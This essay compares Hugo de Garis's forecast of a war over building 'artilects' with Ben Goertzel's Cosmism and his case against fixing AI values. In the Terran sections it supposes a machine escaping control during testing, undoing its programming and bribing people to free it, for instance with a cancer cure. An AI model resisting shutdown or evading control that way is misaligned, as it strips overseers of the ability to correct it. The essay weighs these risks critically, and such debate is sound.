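# Cosmists and Terrans: Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel on building minds greater than ours

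## The two authors, their books and their terms

"Cosmist" and "Terran" are Hugo de Garis's names for the two sides of a dispute over whether people should build artificial minds that may replace them. De Garis is an Australian computer scientist who spent the 1990s trying to build what he called artificial brains. A Cosmist, in his sense, favours building machines vastly more intelligent than any human and accepts the risk that they wipe out humanity, while a Terran opposes building them because of that risk. De Garis expects the dispute to end in a world war.

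Ben Goertzel, an American researcher, works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with roughly the breadth of human intelligence. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) used the word "Cosmism" for a much gentler idea, a practical philosophy of joy, growth and choice for all minds, human or not. He and de Garis are friends and borrow each other's vocabulary, so readers can easily miss how much the two meanings differ.

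### Two builders

De Garis came to the question through his work as a doctoral student in Brussels around 1989, when he bred neural networks (webs of simulated brain cells) instead of designing them by hand. A program would generate perhaps a hundred random strings of bits, turn each string into a network, and score the networks on a task such as making a pair of stick legs walk. It then copied the best strings with small random changes, threw out the rest, and repeated the process hundreds of times. Those first networks had 16 neurons each.

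De Garis conceived the CAM-Brain Machine in Japan, and an American engineering firm built it. Its special hardware ran the same process within seconds. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) reports that he had promised a billion artificial neurons by 2001 and that the machine could handle 75 million. Human designers were to wire up to 64,000 evolved modules into one brain. Nobody had yet done so, and he admitted he had no artificial brain to show. In the profile *Hugo de Garis* (undated, from about 2001), Goertzel admired the hardware but noted that the user had to specify the exact output wanted for every input, which can't be done for a skill like dealing with other minds.

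De Garis openly acknowledges that someone who breeds circuits can watch what an evolved network does but has no hope of fully understanding how it does it. Much of his later pessimism about controlling advanced machines generalises from his experience of building these networks.

Goertzel's own list of his books starts with *The Structure of Intelligence* (1992) and includes an edited volume, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2005), and the two-volume *Engineering General Intelligence* (2014). His book of interviews, *Between Ape and Artilect*, also came out in 2014 and takes the word "artilect" from de Garis. When the Manifesto was published, Goertzel had already been research director of the Singularity Institute for AI and chairman of Humanity+, an organisation for people who want technology to extend human abilities.

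### The texts in order

The division into camps goes back to 1989. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article for AI Magazine, de Garis (1989) predicted that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the human brain within one human generation, and that people would know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. He called for a world conference on the matter. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay written in May 1989 and published in a philosophy journal the next year, de Garis (1990) called the supporters "Cosmists" and the opponents "Terras". A mailing-list post filed under August 1997, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, uses the modern form "Terrans" and includes a complaint that it is confusing.

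A book-length draft of *The Artilect War*, marked "Second Version", dates from 2001, and the printed book followed in 2005. In 2008 de Garis condensed the argument to a few pages in a conference paper, also titled *The Artilect War*. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on AGI, and Goertzel was one of the three editors. Quotations from the book come from the 2001 draft, whose wording may differ from the 2005 printing. Sentences that quote the 2008 paper mention it.

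Goertzel's Manifesto began as a series of blog entries in mid-2009, most of them written in a few 18-hour days, and became a book in 2010. De Garis had first used the term "Cosmist" two decades earlier, and Goertzel knew that usage well.

### The artilect and its arithmetic

"Artilect" is short for "artificial intellect". De Garis apparently coined the word, according to *Artilect*, an entry in World Wide Words, an online collection of word histories. The nearest current word is "superintelligence", which means a machine far more intelligent than any human. De Garis has in mind a more extreme machine, with a trillion trillion times human capacity. The 2008 paper derives that figure in a few lines.

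Take the brain first. It has about 10¹¹ neurons (a hundred billion), each with connections to about 10⁴ others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second. So the brain processes

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits per second.

Now take an object that fits in the hand, about the size of an apple. It contains some 10²⁴ atoms. Suppose that each atom stores one bit, and that each can flip between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, which is 10⁻¹⁵ of a second. De Garis gives the total as "roughly" 10⁴⁰ bits per second. Dividing by the figure for the brain gives

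10⁴⁰ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10²⁴,

a trillion trillion. (His own inputs multiply to 10³⁹, so the ratio should strictly be 10²³. Nothing in the argument turns on a factor of ten.) For a machine the size of an asteroid he puts the rate at 10⁵², and the ratio rises to 10³⁶.

The 2001 draft also uses the figure 10⁴⁰, but in a different calculation, where it is the number of bits an asteroid could store at one bit per atom. De Garis assumes a trillion bits to simulate each neuron and 10¹⁰ neurons per brain, so the asteroid could hold 10¹⁸ simulated human brains. Electronic signals also travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, so he reckons a machine no smarter than a human student could do the work of a four-year doctorate in 30 seconds.

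The storage figure rests on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. De Garis extended the trend down to a single atom per bit and arrived at about 2020. That year passed without any such device, and the memory chips now on sale still use many atoms for each bit. The missed date weakens his timetable more than his upper limit on storage, because the apple still has its 10²⁴ atoms whenever engineers learn to use them. The femtosecond figure has weaker support. The paper asserts it without argument and also assumes that every atom in a solid block can keep flipping at that rate.

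Heat is a further difficulty, which de Garis did recognise. An ordinary logic gate destroys information. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, so the output is not always enough to determine the inputs. Each lost bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A hand-held device that lost a bit at each of 10⁴⁰ steps a second would therefore give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis's answer is reversible computing, which uses gates that have as many outputs as inputs and lose no information. The machine runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to its starting point. He regards the switch to reversible computing as only a matter of time. The figure of 10⁴⁰ depends on that switch happening and on the technique working almost perfectly at the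 scale of atoms.

Even if all this is granted, the calculation measures only processing speed, which does not by itself amount to intelligence. De Garis concedes this in the 2008 paper, where he says that the best supercomputers of the day came close to his figure for the brain but were "far from being intelligent by human standards". He thought the missing piece was knowledge of how brain circuits work, which neuroscience would have to supply. His conclusion about godlike machines is therefore conditional and begins with "if".

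In the draft he takes up the same objection from colleagues and from the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that a conscious, intelligent machine needs more than computing power. De Garis says he is open to this, but replies that human beings are an existence proof. Nature assembles molecules into intelligent, conscious creatures, so it is possible, and science can copy the method. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks machine intelligence impossible, but it gives less support to his number. A human brain shows that matter can support a human mind. It doesn't show what a trillion trillion times as much processing would achieve, or even what unit would measure the result. De Garis hoped that a future "intelligence theory" would provide the answer. The dispute between Cosmists and Terrans doesn't depend on the number, though, since a machine only somewhat beyond human ability would already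 raise the question of who is in charge.

### One word, two philosophies

De Garis's draft lists "cosmist" among the words he coined, but "Cosmism" is older. Goertzel traces it to the Russian Cosmists of the nineteenth century. The best known of them was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a pioneer of rocket theory, who believed that settling space would perfect the human race and make it immortal.

Goertzel chose the word "Cosmism" "basically for lack of a better one". "Transhumanism" seemed to him to keep the focus on humanity, and "Singularitarianism" is tied to one particular future, in which technology suddenly advances uncontrollably. He means his Cosmism to guide people's lives whether or not that happens. He asks people to explore, understand and enjoy the universe, and to treat every belief as open to revision.

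Goertzel calls de Garis a "friend and colleague" in the Manifesto's short chapter on the history of the term "Cosmism". He takes his definition of de Garis's Cosmism from an encyclopedia. In that definition, the fate of one species on one planet seems insignificant compared with the fate of the universe. Goertzel judges this use of the term "generally harmonious" with his own, though "not precisely identical".

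De Garis's Cosmism is a position on a single decision, and by definition it includes a willingness to risk human extinction, which Goertzel's does not require. Someone who wanted joy and growth for every mind, and for that reason refused to gamble with eight billion of them, could agree with most of Goertzel's Manifesto and still count as a Terran in de Garis's scheme. De Garis also imagines extreme Cosmists who value one artilect above a trillion trillion human beings. They would find it hard to accept the Manifesto's principle of compassion for all sentient creatures.

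### Two ways of putting humans first

Readers can also confuse two quite different attitudes on the other side of the dispute, because both can be called human-centrism. Terrans think we should not build superintelligence at all. Others want to build it but hold it to human values, so that it still cares about what people care about however intelligent it becomes. Much current work on AI alignment has this second aim.

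Terrans don't oppose all AI. De Garis's glossary describes a ban on artilects "beyond a certain intelligence level", which leaves plenty of room for useful machines below that level. One reader whose letter he prints in the draft proposed stopping just short of the artilect and destroying any machine that recognises itself in a mirror. De Garis classes the letter as Terran opinion.

Another letter-writer favoured ultra-intelligent machines and suggested putting "respect for humanity" into the basic software of the early ones, to be copied into every later generation. The glossary defines a Cosmist as anyone who wants to see artilects built, so this person counts as one. But the letter-writer was unwilling to accept human extinction for the sake of building them, and hoped to prevent it through their design. De Garis has no name for such people. They do not fit the third camp in the 2008 paper,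 the Cyborgists (his word there is "Cyborgs"), who want to become artilects by adding machine parts to their brains.

The gap comes from the definition of an artilect. In his 1989 essay, de Garis accepts that engineers will build machines that are clearly intelligent and totally obedient, but he says these "are not artilects". His subject is machines that experiment on their own structure, and he first defined Cosmists as people who would give these machines "freedom to evolve as they wish". By this definition, nobody can build an artilect and also keep it to human values, so the only choice is whether to build one. But the definition doesn't settle what is possible. If someone built a superintelligence that kept its concern for people, de Garis's argument would show only that it shouldn't be called an artilect.

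De Garis also argues that a moral code installed at the start might not last. In the essay, he reasons that every mind has some top-level structures that no higher structure evaluates. A machine that altered those would have no standard left for judging the change, except perhaps its own survival. In his reply to the letter-writer, he adds that random mutation would alter any protective circuit, and that a clever enough artilect could undo its programming if it chose to. The mutation argument applies to machines bred the way he bred his networks, but is weaker for machines built in other ways. The argument that an artilect could undo its programming is more general, but he would need to explain why a machine that cared about people would choose to stop caring.

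In his later writing, Goertzel mostly argues against the second kind of human-centrism, the attempt to tie a superintelligence to the values people hold today. His arguments do not necessarily count against the Terran position. If nobody can make human values last in a mind that rewrites itself, a Terran will take that as one more reason not to build it.

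## De Garis's case for artilects, case against them and predicted war

De Garis writes that the Cosmist arguments for building artilects must be "overwhelmingly powerful" to outweigh the possible end of the human species, since nobody can guarantee an artilect's goodwill. He offers six arguments, and the one he finds strongest comes from astronomy.

### The Cosmist case

De Garis argues from what he calls the "big picture". The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in one galaxy among billions, and a human life lasts about eighty years. An artilect could live for ever, leave the Earth and spend billions of years working out how the universe functions. On this scale, the loss of one species on one planet seems to him a small matter.

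It is hard to see why size should determine importance. An artilect as big as an asteroid is also tiny compared with a galaxy, and if people don't matter to the universe, artilects won't either. De Garis also thinks it almost certain that a vast number of other civilisations have already built artilects. If so, deciding not to build them here would make very little difference to the universe, whereas human beings, as far as anyone knows, live only on this planet. The long view also gives Cosmists no reason to hurry. They could spend a century learning to build artilects safely, and the delay would be negligible in a universe billions of years old.

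His second argument is more personal. De Garis dismisses traditional religions as superstition, but in his fifties, after his second wife had died and as many of his friends were dying, he began to feel what draws people to them. Cosmism gave him awe and a purpose without contradicting any science he knew. He imagined that with ten per cent more intelligence he might follow string theory more easily, and that with another ten he might feel what Einstein felt. He saw no reason to stop there. But if he grew into an artilect the size of an asteroid, the man he had been would be lost among its 10⁴⁰ components. He decided he might as well build the artilect from scratch and think of it as his child, so his wish for immortality led him to become a Cosmist rather than a Cyborgist.

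The third argument is the attraction of building gods. An artilect would be something to worship that people could make, and it would outlast them. "An artilect would be a magnificent pyramid," de Garis writes. He adds that curiosity is in our genes and that people in a rich, peaceful world would get bored without some great project. Together with his last two arguments, commercial and military demand, this may be a reason to expect that people will build artilects, but it doesn't show that they should.

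De Garis tells a story to explain why he is a Cosmist at heart. A visitor with godlike powers comes to Earth three billion years ago, when the only life is bacteria, and alters their DNA so they can never evolve into anything with more than one cell. There will be no plants, no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. Most people will feel that this is a tragedy. De Garis then asks what the artilects' equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth would be, and answers that we are too stupid to know.

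The story shows that we can regret the absence of something greater than what exists, but we regret this particular loss because we are among the things that would have been lost. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs also made room for us, but our gladness would have given a dinosaur no reason to welcome it. The people whom de Garis asks to step aside have plans and children to care about, unlike bacteria. The bacteria also survived and still vastly outnumber us, so in the history the story describes, the newcomers ate many of the old inhabitants but lived alongside them.

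The story does give someone who thinks great achievements are good in themselves, whoever enjoys them, a reason to want artilects to exist some day. But that reason is not nearly strong enough to justify accepting human extinction to get them. And unlike the visitor, whose act is permanent, people who decide against artilects can change their minds.

### The price of an artilect

The more extreme Cosmists in the draft defend the risk with a number. For them, de Garis writes, one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings, or 10²⁴. Suppose that the world holds ten billion people (10¹⁰), and that some project will certainly kill them all but has a probability p of producing a single artilect. The gain balances the loss when

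p × 10²⁴ = 10¹⁰, so p = 10¹⁰ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁴.

Even a one in a hundred trillion chance of success would be enough to justify building artilects. The calculation already assumes that everyone dies, so no estimate of the danger could change the result, which depends entirely on the figure of 10²⁴.

De Garis gives no argument for that figure. It equals his ratio between the processing speeds of a hand-held artilect and a brain, which suggests where he got it. But if speed measured worth, the best supercomputers of 2008, which de Garis put close to the brain's rate, would each have been worth roughly one human life, and switching one off would have been a kind of killing. Elsewhere in the draft, his Cosmist leaders equate an artilect with "trillions of trillions of trillions" of people, which is a trillion times more. Since the figure can change that much within one book without affecting the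 argument, it doesn't measure anything.

If an artilect were worth fewer human lives, the risks would start to matter. At a million people each, it would take ten thousand artilects to balance the loss of ten billion people, and a Cosmist would have to ask how likely the project was to produce that many. De Garis himself says he is not the type who could calmly sacrifice a billion lives for one artilect.

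### The Terran case

The Terrans' case begins with the fact that extinction is permanent. A government that bans artilects can lift the ban fifty years later, when people know more, but nobody can undo a decision to build artilects that then wipe out humanity. Terrans can make this argument without estimating how valuable artilects would be.

De Garis bases the next step of the argument on his own laboratory work. He thinks a brain's roughly 10¹⁵ connections are too many for anyone to design, so engineers will have to breed artilects as he bred his networks, without knowing how they work. A bred circuit can pass every test and still do something unexpected in a situation that nobody tried. Testing a machine of human ability or more is also dangerous, because it might improve itself beyond anyone's control during the tests. Engineers now train their largest networks by calculating how to adjust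 each connection instead of relying on random mutation. But they still don't choose the connections one by one or fully understand the result, so much of the Terran worry applies to these networks too.

De Garis allows that artilects might be grateful to the species that made them, but says that nobody could count on it. He points out that people swat mosquitoes, even though a mosquito consists of billions of cells, each as intricate as a city, and no twentieth-century scientist could have built one. One of his correspondents objected that humans evolved past apes without wanting to exterminate them, and de Garis replied by pointing to how we treat cows and pigs. We can't predict from either comparison what an artilect would do, and Terrans object to building artilects because of that uncertainty.

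Other readers suggested putting a bomb inside every machine, or keeping the machines away from weapons. De Garis replied that a clever machine could bribe people to free it, for instance with a cure for cancer, and that destroying an intelligence spread across a network would do too much damage to the economy that relied on that network. Only the bribery argument assumes that the machine wants to survive, an assumption he acknowledges.

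So the only way to bring this risk to zero is not to build artilects. De Garis also gives the Terrans a better argument than the demand for zero risk, which sounds unreasonable because people accept small chances of death every day. Before we accept a risk as small, we need some grounds for thinking it small, and nobody can calculate the behaviour of a mind too complex to understand. A ban would deprive people of whatever cures and knowledge artilects could have provided, and every other threat to the species would remain. A Terran can admit all of this and still prefer a poorer future to extinction.

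### The grain of sugar

Cyborgists hope to avoid the quarrel by having everyone become an artilect, which would leave no humans to feel threatened. De Garis responds by imagining a young mother who adds a piece of computing material, no bigger than a grain of sugar, to her newborn's brain. The grain has trillions of times the brain's capacity, so only about a trillionth of the child's mind will now think human thoughts. In de Garis's view, she has in effect killed her baby and replaced it with an "artilect in human disguise". This makes things worse for Terrans, because they can no longer tell by looking which of their neighbours to fear.

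The story works because the grain is so powerful. An implant that only doubled the child's memory would leave the child recognisably human. De Garis accepts that the human and artificial parts of an early Cyborg might contribute about equally, and his argument is weaker for that stage. He is more convincing about pace. The compromise would end the conflict only if all of humanity changed at the same speed, and he expects millions to refuse. Even people who want to merge with machines may not be able to keep up with them. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, compared hoping to merge to standing in front of an oncoming train and trying to hitch a lift, according to *Future Technology*, an account of the talk.

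### The path to war

De Garis expects the conflict to grow out of household robots. Families buy robots that clean, teach and talk, and replace them every few years with cleverer models. Eventually they start to wonder how clever the machines will get. Then there is a serious failure, such as a robot poisoning its owners' drinks or robot soldiers getting out of control. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a certain level of intelligence, but countries that depend on the industry resist for a time, and committed Cosmists go abroad or underground.

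His two versions differ from here. In the draft, a few hundred Cosmists set up a secret colony on an asteroid, posing as miners or as a religious order, and build weapons as well as artilects. The Terrans find out and threaten to destroy the colony, and the Cosmists threaten the Earth in return. In the 2008 paper, de Garis has the war start on Earth. Assassins kill the heads of robot companies and arsonists burn the factories. The Terrans realise that humans will lose any fight against artilects and Cyborgs once they exist, so they must strike first. They seize control of a world government and begin a purge meant to kill millions. The Cosmists have followed the Terrans' arguments and drawn the same conclusion. They are armed and hit back at once.

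In de Garis's scenario, the Cosmists and Terrans each arm because they expect an attack, and each side takes the other's arming as proof that an attack is coming. He compares this to the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, but those two never fought the war that people feared. His scenario is more dangerous in one respect, because the Terrans' chances shrink with every year they wait, which gives them a reason to strike early. The United States had a similar reason until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but it didn't attack, so governments can have stronger reasons not to.

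One letter made de Garis think harder than any other. Its writer pointed out that if machines went from modest to superhuman ability quickly enough, the two camps would have no time to form, let alone fight. De Garis agreed, but he expected the increase to take decades and thought five to ten years would be enough for the public to react. His dates have not held up well. He didn't expect the increase to begin before 2030, but people were chatting with machines every day well before then. Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, reports that de Garis was advising on a Hollywood film and believed the issue would be mainstream by 2014, but the public argument came later than he hoped.

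Others have expected similar machines without expecting such a war. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks humans will merge with their technology, took the optimistic side against de Garis in a BBC programme. A Think with Google article about him, *transgressive man*, quotes him as "optimistic that we'll make it through without destroying civilization". In the article, he also says that inventors have to be optimists, which describes his temperament more than it answers the first-strike argument.

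Hal Finney's 1997 mailing-list post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, describes a more specific alternative from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also expected the machines to end up in space but thought they would then leave the Earth alone for some time while their skills matured. De Garis considers several outcomes of this kind in the draft and finds it quite plausible that artilects would leave. But he replies that no responsible Terran leader would risk the species on that, and that the Terrans would hunt down a fleeing colony with missiles that accelerate harder than human passengers could bear. His reply concerns what Terrans would tolerate, so Moravec could still be right about what the machines would do.

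### Counting the dead

De Garis calls the result "gigadeath", a war that kills billions. In the 2008 paper, he bases this estimate on a graph of deaths in the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). He extends the curve to the late twenty-first century, where it reaches billions.

The answer depends heavily on how one draws the curve. If the Second World War killed 75 million people, the toll multiplied by 75 between 1815 and 1945, and at the same rate a war in 2090 would kill about nine billion. A straight line through the same two points gives about 160 million. Growth at the rate between the two world wars gives some 90 billion, far more people than are likely to be alive. Three points aren't enough to show which of these to believe, and no war since 1945 has come near the toll of the Second World War. Modern weapons may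 well be capable of killing billions, but the graph gives no good reason to call that the normal size of a future war.

The Terrans would say that even such a war is better than extinction. Suppose the war would kill half of the people alive and certainly prevent artilects, which would otherwise kill everyone with probability p. The expected share of people killed is one half with the war and p without it, so the war saves living people on average only if p is more than 50%.

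The Terrans' actual plan looks far less deadly, because they mean to kill only a few million Cosmists. If five million died out of eight billion, the killing would save lives on average if p were above about 0.06%. But de Garis predicts that the plan will fail because the Cosmists will be ready, so a Terran leader who believed him would have to use the larger figure.

Counting future generations changes the result. Suppose that the survivors of the war rebuild, and that for every person now alive a hundred more will live later if the species survives. Extinction now costs 101N lives and the war still costs N/2, so the break-even point is

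p = 0.5 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%.

If the argument counts enough future descendants, even a tiny risk of extinction would justify almost any war that left some survivors. The reasoning has the same form as the Cosmist calculation, because in both a huge imagined future outweighs everyone now living. The Terran version is less extravagant, since it counts each future person as no more than one, but anyone who distrusts the reasoning when Cosmists use it should be wary of it here too.

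All these sums also assume that the war stops artilects from being built. De Garis, however, expects new Cosmists to appear after every defeat and to win after several rounds of fighting. If the war only postpones artilects and leaves the risk as high as before, it saves no living person, whatever the value of p. De Garis argues that humanity has a better chance of surviving a war among humans than a decision by artilects to exterminate it. That is surely true, but the Terrans would be choosing between a war and the risk of such a decision.

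### The lecture votes

De Garis ends his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. He had expected about one in ten to say yes. Usually each side gets between 40 and 60 per cent, and he thinks such an even split will make the conflict more bitter.

At first de Garis suspected that people new to the question were answering at random, which would also produce an even split. So he changed his talks to emphasize the horrors of gigadeath and the strength of the Terran arguments. The votes stayed near the middle, and he concluded that individuals are torn over the question. But random votes would also have stayed near the middle after he changed his talks, so his test didn't rule out his first explanation.

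The votes are weak evidence in other ways. The voters had chosen to attend a lecture about godlike machines, and the lecturer was a Cosmist who admits he picked the two labels to favour his own side. He doesn't report how many people voted. Voters could not answer "later" or "only if someone can show it is safe", though many probably held one of those views. To learn what the public wants, someone would have to survey a random sample and offer those answers too.

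Even a real split of this kind would not make war likely. People who feel strongly both ways, as de Garis says most of his listeners do, would be unlikely to join a campaign of extermination. In the draft he also predicts that most people will side with the Terrans once they come to fear the machines, so the war he describes doesn't depend on an even split.

### Terran in public, Cosmist in private

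For about ten years de Garis presented both cases and refused to choose, until his friends called him a hypocrite for demanding a choice from everyone else. He then chose the Cosmists, but he writes, "So publicly I'm Terran," and "Privately I'm Cosmist." By "publicly" Terran he means that he is raising the alarm so that people can stop the Cosmists in time if a majority wants to. He was not calling for an end to his own research. He thought human-level machines were decades away and that simpler ones would free people from dull and dangerous work.

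The Crypt Newsletter, which de Garis quotes at length, mocked him for warning of a catastrophe he was about to set in motion while he looked for a Hollywood agent to help sell the story. He replied that the people who build artificial brains see what is coming before anyone else and have a duty to tell the public. This is a decent reason for a brain builder to speak up, but it doesn't explain why he should go on building. For that, he appeals to the dream itself, which he says has a "hypnotic pull" on him.

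De Garis admits that his position troubles him. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he had a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants. When people told him after lectures that he deserved to be killed if he carried on, he congratulated them on being among the first Terrans. In the draft, he asks himself whether he would continue if he knew for certain that billions would die. He says his "cold Cosmist side" would push ahead, but the rest of him finds the idea repulsive. He leaves the question unresolved and says he will have to learn to live with it.

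## Goertzel's Cosmism and the case against fixing AI's values

De Garis never settled whether he would carry on if he knew that billions would die. Someone asked Goertzel a similar question, whether he would stop if he knew that developing AI would directly harm a massive number of people. He replied that a path to AGI that required mass destruction was probably a poor one, and that people could find a better one. He is confident that he can avoid the choice because of the three values at the centre of his Manifesto.

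### Joy, growth and choice

Growth, the simplest of the three, is the creation of new patterns out of old ones. Goertzel defines a pattern as anything that represents something complicated in a simpler way. For example, the rule "add two each time" can represent a long list of even numbers. He wants continuity as well as novelty, so destroying everything and starting again would not count as growth.

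Joy is the feeling of increasing unity, of separate things coming together. Choice requires individual minds that decide things for themselves. Goertzel writes that a universe could contain joy and growth without any individuals, so choice is the only one of his three values that secures a place for them. Compassion means caring about all three beyond the limits of one's own mind, and none of the definitions mentions human beings. Goertzel (2004) had combined joy, growth and choice before 2010, writing of "Voluntary Joyous Growth" in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*.

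Goertzel offers no proof that these are the right values, because he thinks science and mathematics can't prove any system of values, and people can adopt Cosmism or not. He calls this attitude "creative nihilism", the belief that nothing has absolute value, which leaves people free to explore. He expects to change his own mind about parts of the book, and thinks more advanced minds may find all of it silly.

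Because of this modesty, Goertzel can't show that a Terran who values the human species above growth is mistaken. He can only invite the Terran to care about something else, and a Terran who declines will still have to live with the machines other people build.

The three values can also conflict, and Goertzel gives no rule for weighing them. He advises people to "obsolete the dilemma" by changing the technology or the point of view until nobody has to choose. Laboratory-grown meat, for example, would end the dispute over killing animals for food, and better birth control would end much of the dispute over abortion. This is good advice when a problem can wait, but extinction leaves nobody to benefit from a later solution. Elsewhere in the Manifesto, Goertzel sees a strong argument for moving fast, because many uncoordinated groups, some of them military, are developing dangerous technologies.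 But moving fast leaves less time to find ways to avoid the choice.

### Does Cosmism accept extinction?

In a chapter called "Does Cosmism Advocate Human Extinction?", Goertzel admits that joy, growth and choice could all exist without humans. He defends humanity on the grounds that abolishing it by force would violate choice. He wants people to willingly transform themselves into something more joyful, but those who would rather stay as they are, whom he calls "legacy humans", may do so.

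However, Goertzel sets the condition that legacy humans may not diminish the joy, growth and choice of others. He expects that some balancing will always be needed, but he doesn't say who will do it. Voters who banned AGI would limit somebody's growth, so on a strict reading the condition rules out the main policy Terrans want.

Goertzel then imagines two worlds. In one, humans dominate a static, depressing, fascist society. The other is joyful, growing and free, and contains no humans. He says the Cosmist choice is obviously the world without humans. In Cosmism, people matter as sentient beings but are not "uniquely important", and if their survival violently contradicted higher and broader values, "then the values would win."

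He considers this scenario extremely unlikely, partly because humans will be so much weaker than the minds they create that they couldn't disturb the future much even if they wanted to. But that doesn't settle the choice, because even a far-fetched case can show which of two things someone puts first, and the ranking still holds in less extreme cases. His reason also isn't very comforting. If humans are too weak to threaten the new minds, they are also too weak to defend themselves, and will depend on those minds caring about the choices of legacy humans.

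The example is also too easy. Many people who love humanity would hesitate to keep a fascist world going for ever. A harder test would compare a decent human world, with some growth and plenty of ordinary happiness, with a world that has much more joy and growth but no humans. Only choice could then favour the human world, so it would matter how the humans had disappeared. Machines that killed them would have violated their choice enormously, but there would be no violation if every one of them had gradually decided to become something else. Goertzel leaves this out of his description of the two worlds.

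The chapter closes by asking whether we should try to guarantee the welfare of the human race. Goertzel's "gut feeling" is that a permanent guarantee would be very hard to get, and that fundamental growth always involves risk. He thinks people could come closer to guaranteeing a peaceful "controlled ascent" for those who want to increase their powers gradually. That offers more safety to people who agree to change than to those who don't. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also doubted that any guarantee was possible, but they thought developers could try to improve the odds without either holding AGI back or plunging ahead recklessly.

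### The two Cosmisms compared

De Garis's extreme Cosmists value the artilect itself and would accept almost any number of human deaths to build it. Goertzel values things that any mind can have, so a vast intelligence that felt no joy and never changed would be worth little to him.

The two men are closer on risk. Goertzel is willing to build AGI without a guarantee that humanity will survive, which makes him a Cosmist by de Garis's definition. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate on the show Doom Debates, Liron Shapira asked him for the probability of doom. He chose "π percent" because he thinks there is no rational way to estimate it. The Terrans don't know the odds either, and conclude that nobody should build the machines. Goertzel replies that waiting is also risky, because people may well destroy themselves without AGI, using nuclear or biological weapons.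 He would even double the speed of everybody's AI research, because he thinks his own team would still finish first.

One principle in Goertzel's Manifesto is that battles with the "enemies" of Cosmism are probably not the best way to achieve its goals. He accepts that people can't avoid every violent struggle, but he would rather think of "Us versus Them" as "We versus Us" and look for solutions that benefit everyone. This might keep a quarrel from turning into a war, but it would help less once each side believed the other was about to strike, which is how de Garis predicts the war will begin.

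Goertzel now worries that governments will fight over who controls advanced AI, not over whether to build it. He told Shapira that the most dangerous period would come between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when the leaders of the United States, China and Russia might each control an early AGI and rush its upgrades to beat the others. Governments and companies already compete to build advanced AI, but de Garis's two armed camps have not yet appeared.

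In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Goertzel adds that AI could destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, leading to terrorism and fascist crackdowns. The essay is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In it, Goertzel borrows de Garis's word "Gigadeath" but uses it to mean human extinction caused by AGI.

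### Minds that outgrow themselves

Goertzel's later argument against fixed values begins with a theory of what a mind is. He thinks Yudkowsky mistakes intelligence for pure optimisation, the skill of steering the world towards a set goal. He prefers the idea of open-ended intelligence, which he takes from his friend David Weinbaum's doctoral thesis and explores in his 2024 book, *The Consciousness Explosion*.

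Goertzel told Shapira that an intelligence is a complex, self-organising system with two drives. Individuation maintains its boundaries and keeps it the same system, while self-transcendence leads it to grow beyond its earlier forms. The drives conflict, but each also depends on the other. A child who changed in every respect overnight would not have grown up, because the result would be a different person. The Manifesto's definition of growth already combined the two drives, since it required new patterns that continue old ones.

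Because of this theory, Goertzel doubts that a brilliant machine would devote itself to one stupid goal. People who fear such a machine usually rely on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel told Shapira that this was probably true but called it "dishonest and misleading", because what matters is how likely each combination is in practice. He argues that goals are interwoven with the rest of a mind, and that people will raise an AGI within their own culture, much as he raised his children, rather than pick one at random from all possible minds.

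Goertzel gives fairly thin evidence for a link between intelligence and kindness. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he points out that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also emotionally warmer, and that humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals do. But mammals nurse their young, which could explain their warmth rather than their intelligence. Humans also raise and kill animals on a huge scale, and in the Manifesto Goertzel himself calls it "pretty damn nasty" to do so for a tastier dinner.

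He is also encouraged that training can influence how language models behave. This suggests that developers have some control, but it doesn't show that intelligence brings good values. If equally capable models can learn to behave well or badly depending on their training, that supports the orthogonality thesis. Goertzel admitted to Shapira that he had tried and failed to convince himself that a nasty AGI would become compassionate as it grew.

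Open-endedness doesn't make a system kind either. An invasive weed preserves itself and evolves into new forms, but it can still smother everything around it. Shapira asked whether the drive to self-transcendence would make AI safer. Goertzel found the question odd, since he believes that all complex self-organising systems have this drive, but he answered that on the whole it would, because the alternative seemed worse.

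### The values of 2026

Goertzel described the alternative as a superpowerful machine permanently given the "2026 values of some particular slice of human society". He thought it would go wrong in bizarre ways, and that nobody could keep its values fixed anyway.

If somebody had built such a machine in 1826 and given it the values of the men who governed the United States, it would have protected slavery and kept women from voting, and no later generation could have overruled it. We probably have serious moral blind spots too, and it would be reckless to make them permanent.

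But the people who ended slavery had to persuade others or defeat them, and many of those who fought against it had been slaves. A superintelligence that revises its own values need not listen to anyone. Its values might improve or merely drift, and we need a fixed standard to tell the difference.

Goertzel does have such a standard. When Shapira asked him about developers who simply pushed a neutral AI to superintelligence, he replied that he would much rather build in a compassionate and beneficial goal system from the start. He pictures a basin in the space of possible minds where any system that starts inside will become kind, and he wants to start there. He thinks a suitably designed superintelligence would probably keep its compassion as it rewrote itself.

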